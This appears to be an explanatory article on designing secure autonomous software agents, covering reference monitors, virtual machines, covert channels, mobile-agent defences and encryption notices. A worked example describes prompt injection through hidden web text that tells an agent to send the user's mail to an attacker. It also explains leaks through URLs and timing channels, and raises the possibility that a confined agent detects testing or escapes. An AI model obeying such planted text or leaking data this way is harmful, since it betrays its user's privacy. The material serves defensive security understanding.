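# Security Built into the Design of Autonomous Agents: Encryption Notices, Sandboxes, Virtual Machines and Testing

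## Software agents and the problem of confining a program

A software agent is a program that pursues a task for someone by choosing and carrying out actions itself. A text editor waits for each command, but an agent receives a goal, such as keeping an inbox sorted or finding the cheapest supplier of a part, and works out the steps, often while its user is doing something else. In the 1990s programmers wrote agents that compared prices across online shops or filtered mail, and experimented with mobile agents, which moved between computers during a task. Most agents that companies have released since 2023 run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text. The model writes the next step as text, and other software turns it into an action, such as opening a file, running a command or fetching a web page.

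An agent needs some of its user's authority to do any of this. It opens files that the user may open and sends messages under the user's name. A programming error, or an outsider who steers the agent, can then do damage with the same authority, and the user may find out only afterwards. The problem predates agents. Researchers worked out much of the theory between 1972 and 1975 for large shared computers, and the sandboxes and virtual machines in which agents run today descend from that work.

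### Four harms and three measures

An agent can delete or overwrite its user's files. It can disclose its user's data, for example by sending private mail to a stranger. It can harm other people's systems by flooding a server with requests or breaking into it. When an agent runs on a machine that its user does not own, the machine's owner can also read the data the agent carries, change its code or feed it false results. These harms need separate treatment because a defence against one may not protect against another. For example, a backup can restore a deleted folder but cannot undo the disclosure of private mail.

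Disclosure is also harder to notice than a wrong answer. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) makes this point about programs that one person borrows from another. A customer who gets a wrong answer can use it as evidence in a claim, but a program that quietly passes the customer's data to the program's owner generally leaves no sign.

Designers have relied on notice, confinement and testing. Notices include encryption notices, which are messages or icons that tell the user whether data is encrypted while it travels, and approval prompts, which the user must answer before an agent takes an action. Confinement means running the agent where it can reach only a few things. In testing, developers run the agent before release and watch what it does.

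Notices, confinement and testing give different kinds of assurance. A notice protects only users who read it, understand it and act on it in time. Confinement requires nothing from the user, but a single error in the code that enforces it may defeat it. Testing covers only a sample of cases, so its results apply to real use only as far as those cases resemble what the agent will meet later. An attacker can also study the tests and prepare something they left out.

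### An example agent

An agent might run on a user's laptop, where it can read the user's mail, edit the files in one project folder and fetch web pages. The user asks it to compare a supplier's offers, which requires some of the messages, a document in the folder and the supplier's website. Someone has hidden an instruction on one of the web pages, in white text on a white background, for any agent that reads it to send the user's mail to an outside address.

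This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the fetched page as one run of text, with no reliable way to tell which parts came from the user. In the example, the user and the company that made the agent are honest and the agent contains no hostile code, but it becomes dangerous when it reads the page.

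Security engineers start with a threat model, which states who or what may cause harm and what each is assumed to be capable of. Here the attacker can put text on a web page and receive data at a server. The attacker cannot access the laptop directly but does not need to, because the agent already has access to the mail.

Encryption in transit scrambles data before it leaves one computer and unscrambles it at the other end. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder describe encipherment as a usually reversible scrambling under a secret key, which makes data safe to send through a physically unprotected environment. It prevents someone who taps the line from reading the data, but it gives no protection against the recipient. If the example agent sends the mail to the attacker over an encrypted connection, the attacker can read all of it,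 while anyone tapping the line cannot.

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes (running programs). A program can open a file or send data over the network only through the kernel. A sandbox is any enforced limit on what a running program can read, change or contact. A sandbox for the example agent might expose the project folder and hide the rest of the disk. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on, so a flaw in that kernel can expose every container on the machine. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, run on a real one. A hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Designers in the 1990s also recommended testing agents in virtual machines.

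A sandbox has a host boundary, which separates it from the machine it runs on, and a network boundary, which separates it from other machines, including those on the internet. The hidden instruction in the example never crosses the host boundary. The mail leaves through the network access that the user deliberately allowed so that the agent could fetch pages.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

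Around 1970 the United States Air Force wanted people with different clearances to be able to use the same computers at the same time, with secret and unclassified information stored together. It paid for a study of how to do this safely, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's conclusions. Earlier defences had surrounded the computer with guards, locked rooms and protected lines. The panel instead assumed a malicious user who already has an account and may write and run any program. Those defences do not stop such a user, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the running programs.

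The panel proposed a reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the program may do, and refuses anything else. One can write the list as a table, with whoever acts in the rows and whatever they act on in the columns. For the example agent it might look like this:

| | Mailbox | Project folder | Other files | Web pages |
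|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | read, send, delete | read, write | read, write | fetch |
| Agent | read | read, write | nothing | fetch |

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter it can grant itself any access. The system must always invoke it; if any programs run without the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. In the study's second volume, Anderson equated this last requirement with being able to prove the mechanism correct.

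The panel applied these requirements to a working system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register, which kept a user's program inside its own memory. To read from a disk, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the bounds check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke its check. Treating GCOS III itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could analyse completely, and people had already broken into it in several exercises. Anderson thought that a similar criticism applied to every other system on the market. He also doubted that they could be repaired afterwards, because designers had built them to contain accidents, and security added to a finished system leaves gaps that nobody has listed.

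In his view, testing could not establish that a system was secure. Tiger teams, which tried to break into computers to expose their weaknesses, had succeeded in every case the panel knew of. If a team had failed, the owner would have learned little more, because the system could still have flaws that the team had missed.

The reference monitor handles only part of a system's security. Anderson assumed that the system had identified each user correctly, that guards and locks protected the equipment, that other measures, such as encryption, protected the communication lines, and that the hardware worked. The panel admitted that nobody could yet guarantee fault-free hardware, though in its experience faults had seldom affected security.

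Anderson's rule lets a program make only those references that its user may make. This stops one user's program from reading another user's secrets, but it is too loose for the example agent, whose user may read every file on the laptop, delete them all and write to anybody. Saltzer and Schroeder stated a narrower rule, least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Course slides by Seamons (2017) quote an earlier version from 1974, in which Saltzer applied the rule to every program but only to privileged users. Least privilege is why the agent's row in the table is shorter than the user's. The rule also limits the damage from mistakes, since an agent that cannot write outside the project folder cannot delete the family photographs, whatever caused it to try.

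Least privilege is awkward to apply to an agent. A payroll program needs the same few files every month, and its programmer can list them. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its user has to grant privileges before anybody knows which ones the job will need, and is tempted to grant too many. Saltzer and Schroeder also asked for "psychological acceptability", meaning that a protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. A permission table with hundreds of entries would fail that requirement, however precise it was.

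### How a virtual machine confines a program

The Air Force panel saw two ways to build a reference monitor into a shared computer. All users could share a new operating system built around a small "security kernel", or a control program could give each user a separate virtual machine, as CP-67 already did on an IBM computer. Anderson thought that virtual machines could control a program's execution well enough, but warned that they might restrict the sharing of data too much for some purposes. That trade-off still applies to the agent in the example, because a virtual machine protects everything outside it, but the agent is useful only if somebody brings mail and web pages in.

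Not every processor can run virtual machines properly. In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out a condition under which a processor can support a virtual machine monitor with three properties. A program should have the same effect inside the virtual machine as on the bare computer. Most of its instructions should run directly on the processor, since simulating each one in software is slow. The program should also not be able to reach memory or any other resource that the monitor has not allotted to it. Security depends on this last property, which they called resource control.

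Their model of a computer is simple. The processor executes every instruction in supervisor mode but only some in user mode. A bounds register determines which stretch of memory the running program can address. When the processor blocks an instruction, it "traps", meaning it saves the current state of the machine and jumps to a fixed place in the supervising software. In *Formal requirements for virtualizable third generation architectures*, a set of teaching slides on the paper of the same name, Yan considers this model still the essence of modern machines and gives the method its usual name, trap and emulate.

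1. The monitor takes over the place to which the processor jumps when it traps. It then starts the guest, meaning the operating system inside the virtual machine, in user mode, with the bounds register set to the guest's share of memory.
2. The guest's ordinary instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a word within its own memory, run directly on the processor. The monitor does nothing.
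3. Sooner or later the guest issues an instruction that only an operating system may use, for instance one that resets the bounds register. Because the guest is really in user mode, the processor traps, and control passes to the monitor.
4. The monitor looks at which instruction caused the trap. If the instruction would change the guest's resources, a part of the monitor called the allocator decides what to grant. For any other instruction the monitor runs a short routine that produces the effect the instruction would have had on a real computer, but applies it to a stored record of the virtual machine's state.
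5. The monitor switches back to user mode and returns control to the guest, which carries on from the next instruction.

The scheme fails if step 3 misses an instruction that matters. Popek and Goldberg therefore sorted instructions into two overlapping classes. An instruction is privileged if it traps in user mode and does not trap in supervisor mode. It is sensitive if it tries to change the processor's mode or the program's memory allotment, or if its result depends on the mode or on where in real memory the program sits. They proved that one can build a virtual machine monitor for any conventional computer of this type if all the computer's sensitive instructions are privileged.

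A virtual machine monitor could fail on the PDP-10, a computer of the period, because one instruction did not trap in user mode. The instruction returned the processor from supervisor mode to user mode. If a guest operating system, which already runs in user mode, uses it to hand control to an ordinary program, no trap occurs and the monitor's record still shows the virtual machine in supervisor mode. When the program later attempts something forbidden, the monitor checks that record and carries out the request as though it came from the operating system.

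The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and some machines that violate it can still host virtual machines by other means. Popek and Goldberg also proved a result for a slower "hybrid" monitor, which interprets in software everything the guest does in its own supervisor mode. The PDP-10 could support a monitor of this kind. Processor designers took little notice of the theorem, and the makers of commercial hypervisors later had to work around the consequences. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, by a university teacher, ranks it as the most important result in computer science that people have persistently ignored.

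The theorem assumes that the hardware behaves as the model describes and traps every time it should. It proves only that a correct monitor can exist, so the monitor on a given computer may still be incorrect. The proof supplies the routines of step 4 as enormous lookup tables, which nobody would use in practice. The formal model also omits disks, network connections and interrupts, although an agent acts on the world through such devices. Popek and Goldberg expected the requirements for them to be similar, but did not prove it. The theorem does not cover timing either. Trapping takes longer than direct execution, so a program inside a virtual machine may run at an uneven pace, and the definition of "the same effect" allows for that difference.

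Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing too narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, can lead to false confidence in the system as a whole. They argued that calling a system secure means claiming that it prevents all unauthorised use, and that proving this would require showing that someone had anticipated every possible threat.

### The confinement problem

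A reference monitor and a virtual machine both control what a program may access, but a program can still leak data it is allowed to use. Lampson, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied this problem using the case of a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote and owns. The service needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to prevent it from passing the data to its owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary distinguishes it from "complete isolation", in which no information flows between compartments, which would solve the customer's problem but make the service useless.

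Lampson listed ways the data could escape. The service might store the data and return it when its owner next calls. It might write the data to a file that its owner can read, or send it as a message. It might also encode a few bits or tens of bits in the amounts on the bill, which the owner has to see. Two of his examples, which he credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, are less obvious.

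One of Fraser's examples uses file locks. Many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. A service with permission only to read can therefore signal by opening a file or leaving it closed. The owner's program tries to write to the file and notes whether the system refuses, which gives it one bit per attempt. If two more files serve as clocks, letting each program show when it is ready, the programs can pass a stream of any length without the service writing any data. Fraser's other example needs no files. The service alternates between heavy computing and heavy use of the disk, and a program running at the same time observes how fast the system responds.

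Lampson sorted these leaks into storage channels, such as files and locks; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the system. The categories have since shifted. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a course at the University of Texas, counts locks and power consumption among the covert channels, and uses "timing channel" for signals conveyed by when something happens rather than what happens.

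Lampson's first rule for preventing these leaks was total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. This rule is sufficient, but he rejected it as impractical because even a request to read a disk is a call on the operating system. A milder rule lets the confined program call only programs that are trusted or also confined. The confined program must also keep nothing in memory from one call to the next, so an agent that saves notes between tasks breaks the rule. For the legitimate and covert channels, he proposed masking, which requires that the customer, not the service, determine everything that goes into them. The operating system must then enforce the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding needless disk activity to obscure any signal. He conceded that enforcement might take substantial resources, and suggested as a less demanding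 alternative that the customer accept some leakage and limit its rate.

The example agent violates the masking rule because it reads the mail before deciding which web address to fetch, which is also what makes it an agent. A web address can hold a good deal of text, so the agent could request a page from the attacker's server using an address that ends with a paragraph from the user's mail. The reference monitor would allow the request because the agent has permission both to read the mailbox and to fetch pages. Least privilege does not help, since the job requires both permissions. To satisfy masking, the user would have to fix the list of addresses before the agent saw any mail, but the agent then could not follow a link that a supplier had sent.

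### How much a covert channel can carry

Suppose a designer has cut the agent off from the network and runs it in a virtual machine. An attacker's program runs in another virtual machine on the same processor, as may happen on a rented server. In each hundredth of a second, the agent signals a 1 by computing hard or a 0 by staying idle. The attacker's program reads each bit by timing its own work. Other activity on the machine disturbs the timing, so the program misreads one bit in ten.

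Lampson noted that such a channel is noisy, but that a suitable code can carry information through it reliably however small the effect on the system, provided the effect is not zero. Claude Shannon's theory of communication, from 1948, gives the rate. For a channel that carries ones and zeros and flips each with probability *p*, the capacity in bits per signal is

C = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

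With *p* = 0.1 this comes to 1 − 0.332 − 0.137 = 0.531 bits per signal, so a hundred signals carry about 53 bits. A strong encryption key is often 256 bits long, and at a hundred signals a second it leaks in about five seconds.

The formula gives an upper limit on the transmission rate. It assumes that errors are independent, that ones and zeros are equally likely to be corrupted, and that the receiver knows when each signal begins. Codes approach this limit only for long messages. A real attacker would be slower, though perhaps not by much. If the agent repeats each bit nine times and the receiver takes the majority, the key takes 23 seconds to send and arrives without errors about four times in five.

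Lampson's less demanding remedy is to limit the rate of the leak. If the hypervisor adds so much noise that only one signal a second gets through, and the receiver misreads four in ten, the capacity falls to 0.029 bits a second and the same key takes about two and a half hours. The capacity falls to zero only when the receiver's readings are no more accurate than chance.

Whether any of these rates matters depends on how much data there is to steal. A 100-megabyte mailbox would take 174 days to leak at 53 bits a second, but only 80 seconds over an ordinary web connection of 10 megabits a second. Covert channels are therefore mainly a danger to short secrets such as keys and passwords, though these may give access to much larger stores of data elsewhere.

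Confining an agent's actions is thus easier than confining the information it holds. The kernel can stop the example agent from changing files outside the project folder by checking each attempt to change a file and refusing those that aren't allowed. To keep the mail from getting out, a designer has to find everything about the agent that an outsider can observe, including the order in which it fetches pages and the load it puts on the processor. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A designer can still close the largest channels first, and for an agent that reads mail and fetches web pages, the first candidate is the web request.

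## Security measures for the mobile agents of the 1990s

A mobile agent is a program that can pause a task, move to another computer and resume the task there. General Magic, an American software company, built several in the 1990s. *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents* (Wobbrock, 1998) describes one of them, Night on the Town, which travelled across a network to buy theatre tickets, reserve a table and order flowers. Connections were slow and many devices were online only some of the time, but an agent could search on the seller's machine while its user was disconnected and return with the result.

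Mobile agents created two security problems, because servers had to run strangers' programs and agents had to run on strangers' servers. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-19, catalogued the threats and the known defences. It grouped the threats into attacks by agents on servers, by servers on agents, by agents on one another, and by outsiders on the whole system. NIST withdrew the guide in 2018 because computing had become much more complex, but this classification does not depend on the technology of the time.

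Protecting agents from the servers that ran them proved much harder than protecting servers from agents. Defences for the server grew out of the reference monitor and other work of the 1970s. Most defences for agents could only detect an attack afterwards because, as Jansen and Karygiannis wrote, an agent is completely at the mercy of the machine that runs it.

### Protecting the server from the agent

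A server that accepted mobile agents ran programs that its operator had no chance to review. An agent might search for other people's data, or contain a bug that used up the processor. Agents also often carried a certificate that let them act as their user, which could give them considerable authority. Wobbrock quotes a textbook of the time, *The Agent Sourcebook*, on the danger of handing "the keys to the family jewels" to invisible software.

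Many agent systems used Java, a programming language that Sun Microsystems released in 1995. A Java program travels as bytecode, which is a set of instructions for an interpreter rather than for any particular processor, so the same agent can run on many kinds of machine. Java had four lines of defence:

- The compiler, which turns the programmer's text into bytecode, rejects programs that misuse types of data, for instance by treating a number as an address in memory.
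- The bytecode verifier repeats much of this checking on the receiving machine. The server needs its own check because an attacker can write bytecode by hand and never use the compiler.
- The class loader brings in the parts of a program and keeps downloaded parts separate from Java's own, so that an agent cannot substitute its own version of a built-in part.
- The security manager decides whether a running program may do something risky, such as open a file or contact another machine.

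Jansen and Karygiannis considered the security manager to be, in effect, a reference monitor. However, it does not meet Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof, because it shares memory with the programs it checks, and only Java's type rules keep an agent from altering it. If the verifier passes one program that breaks those rules, the security manager no longer protects anything. Java also could not track how much memory, processor time and network capacity each thread (a separately running part of a program) used, so an agent that obeyed every rule could still starve the others of these resources.

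A Java applet is a small program that a web page sends to the reader's computer, in effect a mobile agent that travels once and brings no memory of earlier work. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, examined the Java language and two browsers that ran applets, Sun's HotJava and Netscape Navigator, and found a significant number of security flaws. Some were programming errors, and others came from browser features that interacted in unplanned ways.

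Navigator allowed an applet to connect only to the server that had sent it, but this rule could be bypassed because the browser identified the server through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. An attacker who controlled the DNS entries for his own domain could list a victim's address next to his own, and the browser would then let the applet connect to the victim. The victim could be a machine on a company's private network that the attacker could not reach from outside. *Securing Java* dates the discovery to February 1996 and notes that Steve Gibbons had independently postulated the flaw. Netscape fixed it in Navigator 2.01.

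Another kind of flaw came from differences between the Java language and its bytecode. The language forbade an applet to create its own class loader, but the verifier accepted bytecode that did so. With its own class loader, an applet could make Java treat data as the wrong type and then escape every other restriction. A follow-up study, also called *Java Security* (1997), covered Microsoft's Internet Explorer as well and traced some of the flaws to weaknesses in the design of the language. These weaknesses affected every browser that ran Java, whereas Netscape could fix a programming error with a new release.

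*Securing Java* lists a dozen further attacks discovered between June 1996 and July 1998, including one titled "Verifying the Verifier". Java kept the security manager despite these attacks, but fewer and fewer people relied on it. Mullan (2021) proposed removing it in *JEP 411* because it had long ceased to be the main protection for Java on users' machines, servers had rarely used it, and maintaining it took a lot of work. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, a guide to Java 24, explains how programmers can do without it.

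Safe-Tcl, a version of the scripting language Tcl, used a simpler scheme in which a visiting script ran in a restricted interpreter that screened out harmful commands before they reached the main one. An operator could set up several restricted interpreters with different rules, for example one for visitors from a partner company and one for everybody else. Jansen and Karygiannis warned that setting the rules required skill, since a careless operator could easily make them too strict or too loose. Someone also had to decide which commands were harmful, and the same command may be harmless for one purpose and dangerous for another.

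General Magic wrote its agents in its own language, Telescript, which let other programs reach an agent's data only through routines that checked the request. Telescript also gave each agent a limited lifespan, after which the agent stopped running wherever it was. The company wanted to prevent malfunctioning agents from wandering the network indefinitely like a virus. An agent could still do quick damage within its lifespan, such as deleting a file.

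### Signed code and proof-carrying code

A server can also decide which agents to admit. In code signing, the agent's author or user computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, and encrypts it with a private key that nobody else has. The server decrypts the fingerprint with the matching public key and compares it with one it computes from the code it received. If they match, the code came from the holder of the private key and nobody has changed it since.

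A signature identifies the signer but does not show that the code is safe. Microsoft's Authenticode used signatures to identify who had signed programs downloaded from the web. Jansen and Karygiannis observed that many users had come to treat a signature as a reason to trust the software, and thought this could end in disaster. They suggested that an independent reviewer should also sign the code, though government evaluations of computer systems had shown that good reviews are hard to get quickly. A mobile agent's signature covers the agent as the user sent it out, but the agent collects data and changes its internal state as it travels, and later servers cannot check those changes against the original signature.

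Proof-carrying code addresses safety. The server's operator publishes a rule, such as one forbidding programs to access memory outside their own area. The agent's author writes a formal proof that the agent obeys the rule and sends it with the code. The server works out from the code exactly what must be proved, then checks that the proof establishes it. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is straightforward, and the server does not need to know or trust the author. If somebody alters the code in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still satisfies the rule.

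By 1999 researchers had shown that proof-carrying code worked for rules about memory. However, proofs could become very large, and each applied to only one type of machine. Developers also had no standard way to state a rule and little automated help in constructing a proof. A more basic limit is that a proof covers only the rule as written, so an agent proven to stay within its own memory can still send a customer's data to a competitor.

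### The Stanford proposals

Jacob Wobbrock's honours thesis in Symbolic Systems at Stanford, dated Spring 1998, examined who should pay when an agent causes harm, and one chapter set out what designers could do to prevent such harm. He developed the argument with Carey Heckman of Stanford Law School. *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (Heckman and Wobbrock, 1999) argues that thoughtful design could remove much, perhaps most, of a designer's legal liability. An injured party who sues for negligence in the United States has to prove that the designer failed to use reasonable care, and safeguards built into the agent would be evidence that the designer was careful.

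Several proposals kept the user in contact with the agent. When a server required a password, the agent would refer the request to its user, who could supply the password or refuse. The thesis also describes an automatic version, in which the user's computer and the server share a password and the user need not be present. It describes a further check, modelled on telephone dial-back devices, in which a computer on the route would identify each agent before sending it on to a destination registered in advance.

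Other proposals dealt with an agent that had gone astray. A recall mechanism would make the agent return home as soon as its user ordered it to. Self-destruction, called "D-Day", would end the agent after a fixed time, as in Telescript, or when it had been out of contact with its user for too long. It could therefore stop an agent that a recall order failed to reach. Both measures would work only if the server ran the part of the agent's code that obeyed the order or counted the time.

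Wobbrock proposed encrypting the data that an agent carried. His example was CyberAgent, a Java-based agent from FTP Software, which encrypted its data at the computer that launched it and decrypted it at the computer that received it, so anyone who captured the agent in between had no key. He illustrated the idea with Netscape Communicator's encryption notification, which told people browsing the web that their connection was encrypted. Such a notice suits a mobile agent less well than a browser. Many people don't read these notices, and those who do would have to be at the screen when the data leaves, but a mobile agent is meant to work while its user does something else.

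Heckman and Wobbrock also wanted to limit what agents decide. They would let an agent apply a clear standard, such as shutting off the power when a machine exceeds 120 kilometres an hour, but not a fuzzy one, such as buying a fabric if it looks attractive. They wanted people to keep the final say on anything crucial, and agents to act slowly enough for people to supervise them. The thesis also proposes a report of everything the agent has done, from which the user could undo unwelcome actions.

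Writing a mobile agent in a language that forbids it to alter other programs does not prevent it from becoming a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Wobbrock argued in the thesis that this restriction would stop worms, but by his own definition a worm transports itself and does not need to attach itself to other programs. A mobile agent can already move, so it needs only to leave a copy behind at each stop. Preventing that requires a limit on copying or on travel.

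The thesis recommends that designers test mobile agents in as many environments as possible before release, and at first let them propose actions without carrying them out. Wobbrock thought that such tests could never be complete, because agents learn and networks change, but he considered a network of virtual machines a safe place to conduct them. A single real computer could simulate several servers for the agent to travel among, and if the agent went out of control, it would damage only the simulated machines.

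He claimed without qualification that an agent running on a virtual machine "cannot escape into the real computer" and "has no way to know it is running on a simulated machine". Confinement makes the trial safe for everybody else, and the agent's ignorance makes the result informative, since an agent that recognised a trial might behave differently in it.

Neither claim follows from the theory of the time. Popek and Goldberg's theorem does not rule out errors in a particular monitor. It also does not cover timing, so a program that measured how long its instructions took might notice the difference. The source Wobbrock quotes next, on artificial life (programs that reproduce and evolve), makes a weaker claim than he does. It describes escape by such organisms as only "quite improbable".

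Elsewhere he cautioned that no system can guarantee complete security and that users should not expect a system to enforce more than it can. He also admitted that referring passwords back to the user reduces the agent's autonomy, because somebody has to be there to answer. Heckman and Wobbrock conceded that asking permission at every server is impractical for an agent that visits many of them quickly. An agent that had to wait for an answer at each of thirty shops would save its user little work, but without those checks it would have the user's authority at all of them.

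### When the server is the attacker

Suppose a user sends an agent to three airlines to buy a cheap flight for no more than $500. The first airline offers a seat for $420. The second would have sold one for $350, but its server reads the agent's data, finds the $420 offer and the $500 limit, and quotes $419. If the third has nothing cheaper, the agent buys the second airline's seat and the user pays $69 more than necessary. This can happen even when the agent and the encryption between the servers work correctly.

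Encryption in transit cannot prevent this, because the second airline is the intended recipient. A processor can execute only instructions it can read, so the server has to decrypt the agent before running it. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, the server can then monitor every instruction the agent executes, all the unencrypted data it brings and all the data it produces there. It can also change the agent's code or data, turning an order to sell into an order to buy, or run the agent on altered software that returns false results. Such software can go undetected because a program cannot easily tell what kind of machine it is running on.

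An agent might carry its secrets under a second layer of encryption, with its own key. But if the agent has to use a secret during the visit, it must also use the key, which the server can read too. The spending limit in the example is such a secret if the agent is to bargain with the airline. Data that the agent only has to bring home is easier to protect. The agent can carry the user's public key and encrypt the first airline's offer with it, while the private key stays at home, so the second airline cannot read the offer. The agent cannot read it either, so nobody can compare prices until the agent returns home.

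Encrypting one airline's offer does not stop the next airline an agent visits from deleting it. To expose such deletions, Bennet Yee proposed that an agent seal each result with a different secret key and destroy the key before moving on. A dishonest server cannot forge results from earlier stops without their keys, and the user, who has a copy of every key, can check all the results. The scheme fails if a server secretly keeps the keys, or the means of generating them, and the agent later returns or visits a server conspiring with it. Günter Karjoth and his colleagues improved on the scheme by having each server sign its result together with the earlier results and the identity of the next server, so that a server that later changes its own result breaks the chain of signatures.

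Some designers avoided the problem by giving up part of the mobility. In Jumping Beans, an agent returned to a secure central computer between visits. IBM's Aglets system let a server refuse agents from any server it did not list as trusted. Jansen and Karygiannis suggested dividing the work between two agents, one that visits shops without authority to spend and another that stays at home with the signing key and completes the purchase. A hostile shop can then mislead the travelling agent but cannot steal the key. This division follows the principle of least privilege and was probably the most practical answer available in 1999.

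### Execution tracing and encrypted functions

Execution tracing lets the user check afterwards how a server ran an agent. While the agent runs, the server records which statements it executes and signs any information the agent receives from outside, such as a price from the server's database. When the agent leaves, the server keeps the full record and hands over a hash of it, which commits the server to that version. If the result looks suspicious, the user demands the record, checks it against the hash and runs the agent again with the same outside information. A different result shows that the server did not execute the agent faithfully.

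The records can be long, and servers have to keep them in case someone asks to check them. People ask only when they suspect something, and the traveller who paid $419 had no reason to. Tracing reveals tampering with the computation, but it doesn't stop a server from reading the agent's data or giving it false data. The server in the traveller's example would pass the check because it ran the agent correctly after reading its data. A server can also sign a false price and give it to the agent, and a faithful replay will reproduce the false result.

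Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin proposed that the server should run the agent without understanding it. In their method, computing with encrypted functions, the user encrypts a function *f* and sends a program that computes the encrypted version. The server applies the program to its own data *x*, and the user decrypts the answer to obtain *f*(*x*). The method needs an encryption scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose that multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

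E(*a*) × E(*b*) = E(*a* + *b*).

Multiplying E(*a*) by itself *n* times then gives E(*na*). A user who wants to rank delivery offers might score each one as twice the price plus 15 for every day of waiting, and want to keep those weights secret. The agent carries E(2) and E(15). For an offer of $200 with a wait of four days, the server computes

E(2)²⁰⁰ × E(15)⁴ = E(400 + 60) = E(460),

and the user decrypts it to get a score of 460. The server learns neither the weights nor the score, provided that the scheme adds randomness when it encrypts, since otherwise the server could encrypt likely weights and compare.

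Finding a scheme for arbitrary functions, not just sums like this one, was an unsolved problem in 1999. Craig Gentry described the first one in 2009, though computing on encrypted data remains far slower than ordinary computing. The agent also cannot act on its answer, which stays encrypted until the agent returns home, unless the designer arranges for a particular result to come out unencrypted. Jansen and Karygiannis added that the server can still refuse to run the program, run it again when it should not, or learn about the function by experimenting with it.

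### Attested secure hardware

Alper Caglayan, a co-author of *The Agent Sourcebook*, saw no obvious way to protect a travelling agent's data unless the agent ran in "a highly trusted environment". Intel and AMD now sell processors that come close to providing one. These processors encrypt the memory of a protected program or virtual machine and decrypt it internally, so the server's own operating system and hypervisor can read only scrambled data.

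The user also needs proof that the remote computer has such a processor, which the processor provides by attestation. When the protected program starts, the processor computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The user's computer checks the signature and checks that the hash matches the expected program. Only then does it send the secrets, encrypted so that only the protected program can read them. In the airline example, the agent could compare prices on the second airline's server without revealing its spending limit to that server.

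The server's owner still supplies the power, the network connection and the outside information, so the hardware cannot stop the owner from refusing to run the agent or giving it a false price. The protection also fails if the processor has a flaw. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, described StackWarp, an attack that lets someone who controls a server interfere with protected virtual machines running on AMD processors without touching the hardware. AMD issued patches for it.

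Physical attacks are harder to repair. In October 2025, American university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device between a server's memory and processor to record the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including keys used for attestation. Someone with an attestation key can falsely claim that an agent will run in protected hardware, and then read everything the agent carries. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protection, but a mobile agent needs protection from the server's owner, who can open the case at any time.

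## What browser users did with encryption notices, 1994 to 2026

In 1998, Wobbrock offered Netscape's encryption notification as a model for agents. Browsers had been showing such notices for about four years by then, but hardly anyone had studied how people responded to them. Researchers have since observed people's responses in laboratories and counted responses to millions of real warnings. Browser makers used the results to redesign the notices, and later removed many of them.

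### Keys, padlocks and warnings

Netscape Navigator, released in December 1994, showed a small key in the corner of its window, whole if the page had arrived encrypted and broken if it hadn't. It also displayed a message when users entered or left an encrypted page or were about to send a form unencrypted, and users could turn off each message permanently. Netscape later replaced the key with a padlock, the symbol Microsoft's Internet Explorer used.

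A key or padlock is a passive indicator, which people can ignore without doing anything. A dialog box interrupts them, as does a certificate warning, which appears when the browser cannot confirm that it has reached the right server. Early certificate warnings were dialog boxes, but in about 2006 browsers began to show full-page warnings that users had to click past to reach the site.

### What an encrypted connection guarantees

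Web pages travel by a protocol called HTTP, which leaves them readable to anyone on the route. HTTPS is the same protocol inside an encrypted connection. Suppose a browser opens an HTTPS connection to a bank at bank.example.

1. The browser and the server exchange numbers from which both can compute a shared secret. Someone who records the exchange cannot compute it.
2. The server sends a certificate, which states that a particular public key belongs to the name bank.example. A certification authority, an organisation that checks who controls a name, has signed it.
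3. The browser checks that the signature leads back to an authority it trusts, that the name matches the address, and that the certificate has not expired. If a check fails, the browser shows a certificate warning.
4. The server signs a record of the exchange with the private key that matches the certificate. This shows that it owns the certificate and has not merely copied it.
5. Both sides derive encryption keys from the shared secret. Each piece of data then carries a check value, which exposes any change made on the way.

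Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) distinguishes key agreement, which protects the traffic, from certificate signatures, which help verify the server's identity. Encryption would be of little use without the identity check, because an attacker on the network could agree one secret with the user and another with the website, then read all the traffic while relaying it.

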